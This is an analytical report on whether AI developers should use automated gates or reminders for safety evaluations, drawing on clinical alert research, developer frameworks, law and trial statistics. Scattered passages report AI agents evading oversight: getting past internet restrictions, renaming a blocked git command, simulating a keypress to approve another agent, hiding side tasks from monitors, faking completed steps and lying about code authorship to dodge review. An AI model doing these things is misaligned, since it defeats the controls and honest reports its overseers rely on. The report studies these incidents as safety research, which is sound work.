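There is much less randomised evidence on prompts in AI development. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) examined a sample of model cards, which are documents that describe an AI model's intended uses, test results and ethical risks. The cards came from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and other sources. Hugging Face displays each model's description under the heading "Model Card" and offers guidance on writing one, but it did not check the content before publication. The heading and guidance were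 clearly not enough, because most developers had not provided meaningful and comprehensive documentation. Concrete measurements on ethical issues were among the most common gaps.

The researchers then built DocML, a tool that works inside the software data scientists use to write and run code. It lists the sections of a model card beside the code, with an explanation of what belongs in each. If the user exports a card with empty sections, a message points them out. The user can export the card anyway, so the message is a prompt and not a gate.

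In a test of DocML, 16 people were randomly divided into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without. Everyone received a model with an incomplete card and had about 40 minutes to work on the model and its documentation. Three people with DocML wrote about ethical issues, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity. None of the people without it did.

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. If the tool had no effect and three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would land in the DocML group by chance one time in ten. Bhat and colleagues add that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. That probably made the groups more alike than they would be at work, where people may not have thought about model cards for months.

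The researchers also tested accuracy by planting three errors in the card, places where it didn't match the code. The people with DocML corrected nine of a possible 24, and those without it corrected ten. So the prompt may have led people to fill in a neglected section, but it didn't help them notice that existing statements were wrong. A prompt to complete a safety report could have the same weakness.

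The gate for a marketing assistant described earlier is closer to a release decision, but the evidence for it is a case study of one company's system with no comparison group. Maiorano shows that the gate rejected two bad builds, but not whether engineers would have caught them without it. The gate was also more lenient than its safety target suggests, because a build that failed three in ten safety tests would still have gone to engineers for a decision.

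In a check of 60 cases, Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts with those of an AI judge that read the assistant's answers. The two agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The gate detected slow responses and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which the judge couldn't detect from the text. The judge flagged poor answers that the gate had passed.

None of these trials tested a gate that holds back an AI model until someone has run a safety evaluation. Meta could run its trial in five weeks because its engineers produce thousands of risky changes in that time, while an AI company may release only a few major models a year. But the company will edit its system prompts and filters far more often. It could randomly assign those edits to a reminder or a gate. It could then count how many reached users untested and how many of them made the product respond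 worse to harmful requests.

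## Where does engineering work differ from clinical work?

Researchers have run far more trials of prompts and gates in medicine than in AI development, so it matters which clinical results would also hold for engineers. A simple answer is that few would, because a company can run every code change through a pipeline that can block it, whereas a doctor with a sick patient has to be free to act.

This answer fits some AI safety checks much better than others. OpenAI's policies, for example, include a test of whether training machines can reach the internet and a judgement of whether a model's dangerous capabilities are acceptable. At each stage of development, the company considers whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", and an internal advisory group may review its conclusion.

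### Whether a machine can do the check

A program can run the internet test without human help. It tries to contact outside addresses from each training machine, and the configuration fails if any attempt succeeds. Nobody has to interpret the result, so this check suits a gate well.

An automated check still tests only what its developers thought of. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an AI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A test that tried a few ordinary web addresses could easily have missed that gap. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, which is a more demanding test.

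Clinical software often lacks the information it needs. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that most medication alerts in one hospital's emergency department did not fit the patient's situation, while the doctors' responses were mostly appropriate. Bad data is one cause. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who receive or manage alerts at a Boston hospital. One clinician explained that staff had recorded itching, a side effect of opioids, as an allergy, so an allergy warning appeared every time someone ordered an opioid.

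Judging a model's capabilities takes expert review, which a gate could require but couldn't carry out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The paper recommends that reviewers first read such a case independently, to avoid groupthink, and then divide up tasks such as checking the research it relies on.

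Wu, Davis and Bell (2012), in *Advancing clinical decision support using lessons from outside of healthcare*, compared doctors' decisions with those of military commanders and business managers. All three groups choose between courses of action with serious consequences, under time pressure and with incomplete information. The researchers left out decisions that a computer can make entirely by itself, because these have little in common with a doctor's. The internet test is the kind of decision they left out, but the capability judgement is like those they compared.

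### Whether all work passes one point

A gate only works at a step that nobody can bypass. Hospital record systems often lack such a step because staff can do the same task in many ways. A clinical leader told Khan and Schnipper that there were at least ten ways to look up which medicines a patient had received, so an alert that appeared in only one of them would miss staff who used the others.

Software can enforce some checks in medicine too, especially when a doctor places an order. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* describes studies in which hospitals removed the option to order certain laboratory tests. Orders and spending fell in all of these studies. When North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, hospitals built the limits into their software. According to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits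 in North Carolina*, one method was to set the default amount to a three-, five- or seven-day supply. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) say that hospitals are increasingly using hard stops.

Software has an advantage over clinical work here, but only if a company sets it up well. The company can build the internet test into the program that starts training runs, which works if researchers have no other way to start one. It can also fairly easily hold a public release at a single checkpoint in the process. Internal use is harder to control because a researcher may be able to load a saved model directly.

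### What a delay costs

If a gate wrongly stops a doctor, a patient may go without treatment, as happened to four people in the warfarin trial. A postponed launch mostly costs the developer money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused one type of training on models meant for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Users also lose something when a model is delayed, but they usually have a recent one already. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its predecessor was less than a month old.

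This makes gates more promising for AI releases than for urgent prescriptions. A developer can tolerate a gate that stops some acceptable models, as long as someone reviews those models within days or weeks.

Urgent security fixes are an exception. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in software. The model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws, so users stay exposed while a gate delays the fix.

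AI developers face this problem with their own safeguards. If people find a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the developer needs to change its filters quickly. A gate that required three days of evaluation first would leave the faulty filters in place during that time, which is more like withholding a drug than postponing a launch.

### Whether a mistake can be undone

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. On 12 June the US government banned non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, and restored it on 1 July with better protection. The suspension stopped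 further use of the model but didn't undo what users had already done with it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it, people can run the model independently of the company that made it, as NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* explains. The company can't recall their copies, just as a surgeon can't reverse an amputation.

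Whether a action can be undone affects the value of a gate more than it affects how well the gate works. A company can partly rely on monitoring and quick withdrawal for a hosted model, but the gate is the last chance to prevent harm from published weights, so it is worth accepting more false blocks there. The internet test falls in between because engineers can stop a badly configured training run but can't take back what the model has already sent to outside systems.

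### How often the decision comes up

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted about 3.7 million interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. About 1,500 rules generated these alerts, and 11 of those rules accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode alerts from those 11 rules about 95% of the time.

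A developer could run the internet test just as often without tiring anyone, because a passing test doesn't need to show a message. Frequent use also provides plenty of data, so if the test wrongly blocks one run in 50, engineers will soon notice and can correct it.

Release decisions are much rarer than clinical ones, even at the current pace. NDTV counted 10 to 12 new or updated models and variants from the major US developers in September 2026, or roughly two per company. Staff are unlikely to develop alert fatigue from a gate they use twice a month, but the company will learn very slowly whether the gate works. If it makes 20 release decisions a year and one in 20 is a bad approval, even ten years of records might not show whether a new gate had halved that rate.

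### How settled the standard is

Doctors broadly agree that combining warfarin with certain antibiotics is dangerous, even if they disagree about a particular patient. The standard for the internet test is even clearer because the policy defines what counts as a failure.

Teams that evaluate AI products often have no such standard. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. The interviewees' evaluation methods included "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. The researchers also cite a study at Microsoft that found proper evaluation mechanisms in only 36.3% of cases. Some of the teams collected systematic results but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the search system or the model. A gate would have stopped their product without showing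 them what to fix.

These were ordinary product teams. A leading AI developer has more money and expertise, but it also has a harder question to answer, because nobody can safely check the test's accuracy by letting a model help with a real biological attack.

An unsettled standard also makes it easier to choose a convenient test. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then defended their model with the ones they picked. A gate that accepted any passing score would reward this, so a company should choose the test and set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

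Automating a check can hide the need for human judgement. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes replacing human approval with an automated policy. In one example, a model must score above 0.95 for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. A program can apply that threshold perfectly, but someone still has to justify choosing 0.95 instead of 0.99.

### Who controls the tool

Clinicians usually can't change an alert that annoys them. At the hospital that Khan and Schnipper studied, a proposed change could pass through several committees and take months. The hospital retired at most two interruptive alerts a month out of thousands, partly because committees were reluctant to give up alerts they had requested. Many alerts had also come packaged from outside suppliers, which hadn't ranked them by importance.

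Engineers can often correct a faulty gate the same day, which is an advantage because a rule can become unsuitable even when nobody changes it. In April 2023, overrides of a Mayo Clinic alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error in the alert's logic, but it no longer suited practice after the organisation stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Similarly, an internet test might start failing good configurations after engineers reorganise the network, but those engineers could update the test at the same time.

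An engineer can use the same freedom to weaken a gate that is working correctly. Zhao's policy is a short program, so changing one number in it could let a blocked model through. Easy editing therefore makes gates more promising only if the person who wants a model to pass can't approve changes to the gate.

### Duty and commercial pressure

Doctors have a personal duty to their patients, and software doesn't remove it. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) considers a doctor in Australia who follows a computer's wrong recommendation and prescribes a fatal combination of drugs. A court would probably hold the doctor responsible. The patient's family would find it harder to win a negligence case against the software's developer, because they would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

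Unlike clinicians, AI engineers and managers generally need no licence, so they have less to lose personally by skipping an evaluation. The lack of licensing strengthens the case for gates, which can partly make up for the missing professional duty. But it also leaves a safety reviewer who refuses to approve a model with no professional body to turn to for support.

Legal responsibility can also discourage checks. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) found through interviews that formal hazard analysis was mostly limited to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Some organisations had been reluctant to look for hazards because knowing about one could make them culpable.

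Commercial pressure is probably the biggest obstacle to careful release decisions. More than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Leaders often resisted this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. A product manager in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), several AI ethics staff said that problems reported in the news after a release had been known beforehand, but fixing them had not been a priority.

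A reminder would have been useless in those cases, since nobody had forgotten the problem. A gate might have helped, but the same pressure can weaken it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations with public commitments and formal oversight. Competition made deployment more urgent and reduced the authority of the people responsible for oversight.

Pressure can also weaken a check without removing it. In 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had days to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. A gate that required only a completed evaluation would have let the hurried one through. OpenAI's decisions to pause training and cancel a release in 2026 show that a company can sometimes resist such pressure.

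Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies in the review were controlled experiments. It is good evidence that staff feel this pressure, but it doesn't show how often companies skip checks as a result.

### How soon an error becomes visible

A training machine that connects to the internet leaves a record, so good monitoring can reveal within minutes that an internet test missed the connection. Engineers can then find out why.

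Errors in judging a model's capabilities may take much longer to appear. People found Fable 5's weakness within three days, because many try to break a new model as soon as it is available. But somebody who uses a model to plan an attack will try to hide it. And if no attack happens, the company can't tell whether it judged correctly or was lucky.

In medicine, a patient may react to a drug within minutes, while the harm from a missed cancer screening may take years to appear. Software faults can also stay hidden. Prictor describes a Korean hospital that introduced a system to prevent excessive doses of high-risk medicines. Doctors still ordered nine excessive doses during the study, and the researchers discovered a programming error only when they re-examined the system. Gates are less promising when feedback is slow, because nobody knows when they need correcting.

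### Software that can be gated and judgements that can't

The table applies these comparisons to both AI examples and to a typical hospital alert.

| | Hospital alert | Internet test before training | Judgement of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine can do it | Partly | Yes | No |
| One enforceable point | Sometimes | Yes, if one system starts all runs | At release, but harder for internal use |
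| Cost of delay | Possibly a patient's health | Idle computers | A later launch |
| Reversible | Sometimes | Partly | Only while the weights are private |
| Frequency | Thousands a day | Every training run | About twice a month |
| Settled standard | Often | Yes | No |
| Who can change the rule | Committees, slowly | Engineers, quickly | Company leaders |
| Personal duty | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Commercial pressure | Some | Low, as the test is quick | High |
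| Error visible | Minutes to years | Usually soon | Days, years or never |

The simple claim applies well to the internet test and to most routine code checks. The capability judgement is more like a difficult clinical decision, and in some ways it is harder to gate, because doctors see many similar patients and can learn from what happens to them. The main advantage of a release decision is that it can usually wait, so a company can insist on a thorough review that an emergency doctor would have no time for.

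### Which clinical findings transfer

The average gains from clinical reminders are a poor forecast for an AI company, because the gains are hard to predict even from one hospital to another. Sittig and Singh, in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, describe eight parts of a clinical computer system that affect one another, including hardware, screen design, staff, workflow, the organisation's culture and outside regulation. The same reminder can therefore have different effects in two hospitals. Sarkar and Samal call the variation between trials extreme, and it remains unexplained.

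Some findings about design should transfer better, because they depend on how people deal with any kind of message. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, reviewed 66 trials that directly compared versions of clinical decision support. Clinicians followed recommendations much more often when the advice appeared automatically than when they had to ask for it. The same should apply to engineers, because someone who doesn't know that an evaluation is overdue won't look for a reminder.

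In the one trial in the main analysis, requiring a response to the advice made a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with the first warfarin trial. Van de Velde and colleagues excluded systems that clinicians had to obey, so their review can't show how well gates work.

Hospitals also have a way to reduce false blocks. Before introducing an alert, the Boston hospital ran it in "silent mode" for up to a month, keeping it hidden from staff but recording when it would have appeared. An AI developer could do the same with a new gate and review each change or model that it would have stopped. This would work well for the internet test, but a month might include only two release decisions.

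The findings about overrides matter more for the capability judgement, where people have to read the evidence and may be in a hurry, than for the internet test, which a program can run and enforce without asking anyone to respond. A complaint from the Boston interviews, that alerts were used to solve problems that needed more staff, is also more relevant to the capability judgement. When doctors didn't finish checking patients' medication lists, the hospital added an alert, which was cheaper than hiring and training pharmacy technicians to help. An AI developer with too few evaluators could make the same mistake by adding a gate. Its models would then wait in a queue, or its evaluators would rush.

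## Which safety checks do AI developers gate today?

The leading AI developers have published many rules about which checks they must do before they train a model, use it internally or release it. Nearly all of these rules describe decisions made by people. The companies' public documents mention very little software that would stop a model from moving forward if a check was missing.

A company may have more gates than it describes, since it has security reasons to keep its internal systems private. All of these developers probably use ordinary gates for code, such as required tests before a merge. This is an inference, though, and even if it is correct, those gates may not check for the result of a safety evaluation.

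### Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. It requires a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead.

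If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks without waiting for its next report. For a model that only staff use, the deadline is 30 days after the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of speeding up AI research. The rule doesn't hold back the model, so staff may have been using it for weeks before the analysis appears.

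Both current triggers also depend on someone's judgement of what is significant, so a program can't detect them until a person records a decision. The 2025 policy that METR quoted had a trigger that software could track, a fourfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 loosened this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

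Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't help small groups cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. A gate could require such an argument but couldn't check whether it was strong.

The thresholds have changed too. Until May 2026, a model met Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Now it must be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its earlier models would have fallen below both versions. But thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only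 one way a model could help. Either way, anyone who had coded the old threshold into a gate would have had to rewrite the gate.

Anthropic also has discretion over which tests to run. It normally evaluates several versions of a model during training and bases its final decision on the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier ones. For a model that doesn't advance the limits of what AI can do, Anthropic may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. Skipping them is a sensible use of evaluators' time, but it means a fixed list of required checks would sometimes block a release that follows the policy.

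### The 24-hour test before internal use

In February 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from its own staff until a set of tests was complete. This is the clearest public example of a gate before internal deployment.

Anthropic arranged a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, the first time it had done this for a model. The model had improved so much during training that Anthropic worried a misaligned version might act against the company from inside its own systems. Previously, staff could use a new version as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could then work in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, where a model can edit files and run commands.

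During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and it was unavailable in tools that let it act on its own. Specialists in alignment, security and the study of models' inner workings ran about a dozen assessments at the same time. These included:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour in simulated situations, which the team also ran with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed
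- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The model refused to help with either kind of theft, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing. It also claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, and sometimes submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

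On the team's recommendation, research leaders lifted the block, and the model became available to staff on 24 February.

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. Typically, the model tried to complete a user's task by unacceptable means, and sometimes it tried to hide what it had done. The company acknowledges that when it first gave these versions to staff, it didn't know how much risk they posed. The 24-hour test did not catch the most concerning behaviours.

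Anthropic's review of the test gives several reasons besides the time limit and the small group of testers. Very long working sessions, which were the company's main concern, are hard to imitate in the automated audit. The worst behaviours are also rare, so testers need many sessions to see one.

Monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses during internal use. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 realistic responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, so testers would need at least 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing it. Replaying real requests can provide large numbers of responses, but the model may behave differently when it can't affect a real system.

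Anthropic describes the exercise as a coarse check for the most acute risks but thinks it was worth doing. It committed to repeating the test for future models, rehearsing it on an earlier version so that technical problems don't use up the time, and running more evaluations inside the tools that staff use. Rehearsals would help with the time limit but wouldn't resolve the conflict between restricting access and testing the model in many different situations. The company could reduce that conflict by letting staff use the model in stages, starting with those whose work gives it the least access to important systems.

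The system card doesn't explain how Anthropic enforced the block. The simplest way would have been to withhold permission to use the model in those tools, which would make the block a hard gate for ordinary staff. But people decided that the test was needed, chose what to run and lifted the block. Nothing in the account suggests that software would have blocked the model if nobody had thought of the test.

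### Has Anthropic repeated the test?

It isn't clear from Anthropic's later system cards whether the company repeated the test before deploying models internally. The cards for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Claude Mythos 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September have no section on such a test. Anthropic may have run it without giving it a section, or may have considered it unnecessary for some models, such as Opus 4.8, which was less capable than Mythos Preview.

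This explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because Anthropic called it the most capable model it had ever trained. Anthropic made substantial internal use of early versions before release and describes how it monitored most of that use. Monitoring can find rare behaviour that a short test misses, but only after it has happened.

A check before internal use matters most for models that developers never release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and doesn't plan to release it. A gate at public release would never apply to this model. The August Risk Report does cover it, but as thezvi points out, the report describes conditions on 15 July, about a month before publication. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked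 for an outside review of the report but had not.

### Blocks on what a model does

Most of the automatic blocking software that Anthropic describes controls what a model can do once people are using it. In Claude Fable 5, for instance, programs called classifiers detect requests about hacking and pass them to a less capable model. These blocks work whether or not anyone completed the required evaluations.

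Similar blocks limit what AI agents can do inside the company, and the agents occasionally get round them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 got past a block on the command "git", which manages versions of code, by giving the command another name. An early version of Mythos Preview started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve that agent's actions. If a company's agents can operate its pipeline, a keypress that opens a gate doesn't prove that a person made the decision.

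In another case, Mythos 5 tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. This suggests that Anthropic requires extra review for some code written by AI, and that the rule relied at least partly on a truthful statement of who wrote the code.

Some checks apply when outside partners test a company's model. After incidents in which its models attacked real systems during evaluations, Anthropic set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. A gate would suit this rule because Anthropic could withhold access until it had confirmed that the partner met each requirement.

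### Rules at the other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to describing an automatic trigger. The company runs automated tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. After a high score, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers further testing or safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. So software can produce the warning, but the framework doesn't describe software that acts on it.

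A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. People also make the decisions in the safety reviews that OpenAI described in 2026. OpenAI's restriction on internet access during training, by contrast, limits what the training systems can reach even if nobody remembers the rule.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company tests models for early signs that they are approaching a level. If a model reaches one, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Corporate governance bodies decide whether to approve the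 release or deployment.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has triggers that a pipeline could detect more easily. The company tests its most advanced models on general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, during the first phase of training, at the end of that phase and before deployment. Strong results lead to a deeper assessment of dangerous abilities. Executive officers or their delegates then decide whether to deploy the model. A program could start the general ability tests at each point, but the framework doesn't commit Microsoft to using one.

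Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sorts models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta promises not to release a model in the "high" category until it has reduced the risk, and to stop developing any model in the "critical" category. A leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 would be the easiest to automate because it contains numerical limits. Besides the limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions, it requires a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The framework doesn't describe a program that enforces these limits, and a limit that allows a model to lie almost half the time would make for a weak gate.

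The table compares the main rules. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published the versions described here in 2025 and may have revised their policies since. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| Developer | Trigger | Check | Who decides | Technical block described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, release | A significantly more capable model | Risk analysis | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive for full Risk Reports | None |
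| Anthropic, internal use in February 2026 | A large jump in ability | 24-hour test | Research leaders | Model withheld from tools that let it act |
| OpenAI | A move to internal use, or a release | Safety review | Company leadership | None for the review; restricted internet access in training |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Safety case | Governance bodies | None |
| Microsoft | Set points in training, and deployment | General tests, then deeper ones | Executive officers or delegates | None |
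| Meta | Development and release of a frontier model | Assessment of catastrophic risk | A leadership team | None |
| xAI | Deployment | Tests with numerical limits | No named approver | None |

### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta has gone further in automating a different kind of check, the reviews of privacy and social harm that it requires before changing products such as Instagram. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

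Product teams used to need approval from human reviewers before a launch. Under the new process, a team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements. The team must confirm that it has met the requirements before it launches.

Current and former employees told NPR that product teams are not experts in these risks and have strong reasons to launch quickly. One former executive expected more products to launch with less scrutiny. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited those decisions, and that people would still assess new or complicated issues. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

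A program can apply a settled rule to thousands of small changes more consistently than a tired reviewer and leave experts more time for difficult cases. But it relies on the product team to describe the project accurately and later to confirm its own compliance with the requirements. If the team leaves a risk out of the questionnaire, the program may never send the project to an expert.

Whether the system works therefore depends on how many serious risks it misses. Meta could measure this by having experts review a random sample of projects without seeing the program's decision. If the audits work this way, their results would be far more informative than the 90% figure, which measures only how much human work the company expected to avoid.

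### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the European Union, California and New York do not require developers to use automated gates for safety evaluations. Their rules require developers to write down a process and, in some cases, to follow it and report the results.

The EU has the most detailed rules on when evaluations are due. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

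The code requires a full risk assessment before a developer puts a model on the EU market. It also requires lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at "trigger points" that the developer defines in its safety framework. These can be based on time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development, or changes in who can use the model or what tools it has. Software could detect most of these triggers, so a developer could fairly easily set up automated reminders or gates for the evaluations.

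The code also lets a developer go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This is a written gate, but the developer itself decides whether the condition is met, and no software has to enforce it. The European Commission, which has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, would usually learn of a missed check from documents or an investigation.

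California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, covering both release and extensive internal use. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. For internal use, they must send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. The state could learn of a model like Anthropic's Model 2 this way, though possibly long after staff began using it.

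A large developer that breaks its own published framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised that software would block any release without a completed evaluation, that promise would be legally enforceable. But the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers both the California law and the EU code. Under the framework, outside evaluators test versions of a model, and Anthropic uses their findings when deciding whether to launch it.

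New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own framework allowed it, but would not have required an automated gate. The final law, which the governor signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes, drops the ban and largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports.

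## When is a noisy evaluation good enough to block a release?

Software can enforce a numerical limit, such as xAI's maximum of 1 in 20 for answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, but the measured rate is only an estimate. A language model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, because its output is usually partly random. The test also covers only a sample of possible requests. The gate is therefore a statistical test, and chance alone will sometimes make it block a model that meets the limit or pass one that doesn't.

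### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose a company sends a model 300 different dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. It can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would produce the same result 22% of the time.

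By the same arithmetic, a zero-tolerance gate can often block an acceptable model. If the company accepts a harmful-answer rate of 0.5%, a gate that blocks after any harmful answer in 300 trials will stop a model with exactly that rate about 78% of the time. The table compares this gate with one that runs 3,000 trials and allows up to 20 harmful answers.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a block: any harmful answer in 300 trials | Chance of a block: more than 20 in 3,000 trials |
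|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | almost 0% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 1% | 95% | 97% |
| 2% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Both gates nearly always stop a model with a rate of 1%, but the longer test causes far fewer false blocks. Before choosing the number of trials, a company should decide which rate it would accept, which rate it would refuse, and how often it can tolerate each kind of mistake. If it doesn't decide which rate it would accept, it can easily pick a gate that blocks almost everything.

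These figures assume the trials are independent. Asking ten questions 30 times each also gives 300 answers, but they mainly show how the model handles those ten questions. If one kind of request in 100 reliably produces a harmful answer, ten randomly chosen questions would miss it about 90% of the time, however often the company repeated them.

They also assume that the grader makes no mistakes. If a grading program wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, the zero-tolerance gate will block a perfectly safe model 78% of the time. Someone should therefore read the flagged answers before the company treats the block as final.

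### Many checks and small differences

A release usually has to pass many checks. If 20 independent checks each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, at least one will block an acceptable model 64% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>).

The company could require stronger evidence before a check counts as failed. Cutting each check's false-alarm rate to 0.25% brings the overall rate down to about 5%. But a check that used to detect a given fault 80% of the time would detect it only about 37% of the time. Keeping the detection rate at 80% would require about 2.2 times as many trials.

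Another option is to repeat a failed check with new requests and block the model only if it fails again. This also gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per check and detects the same fault 64% of the time. But the company has to set the number of repeats in advance. If engineers can rerun a check until it passes, a model with that fault has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts and an 89% chance within ten.

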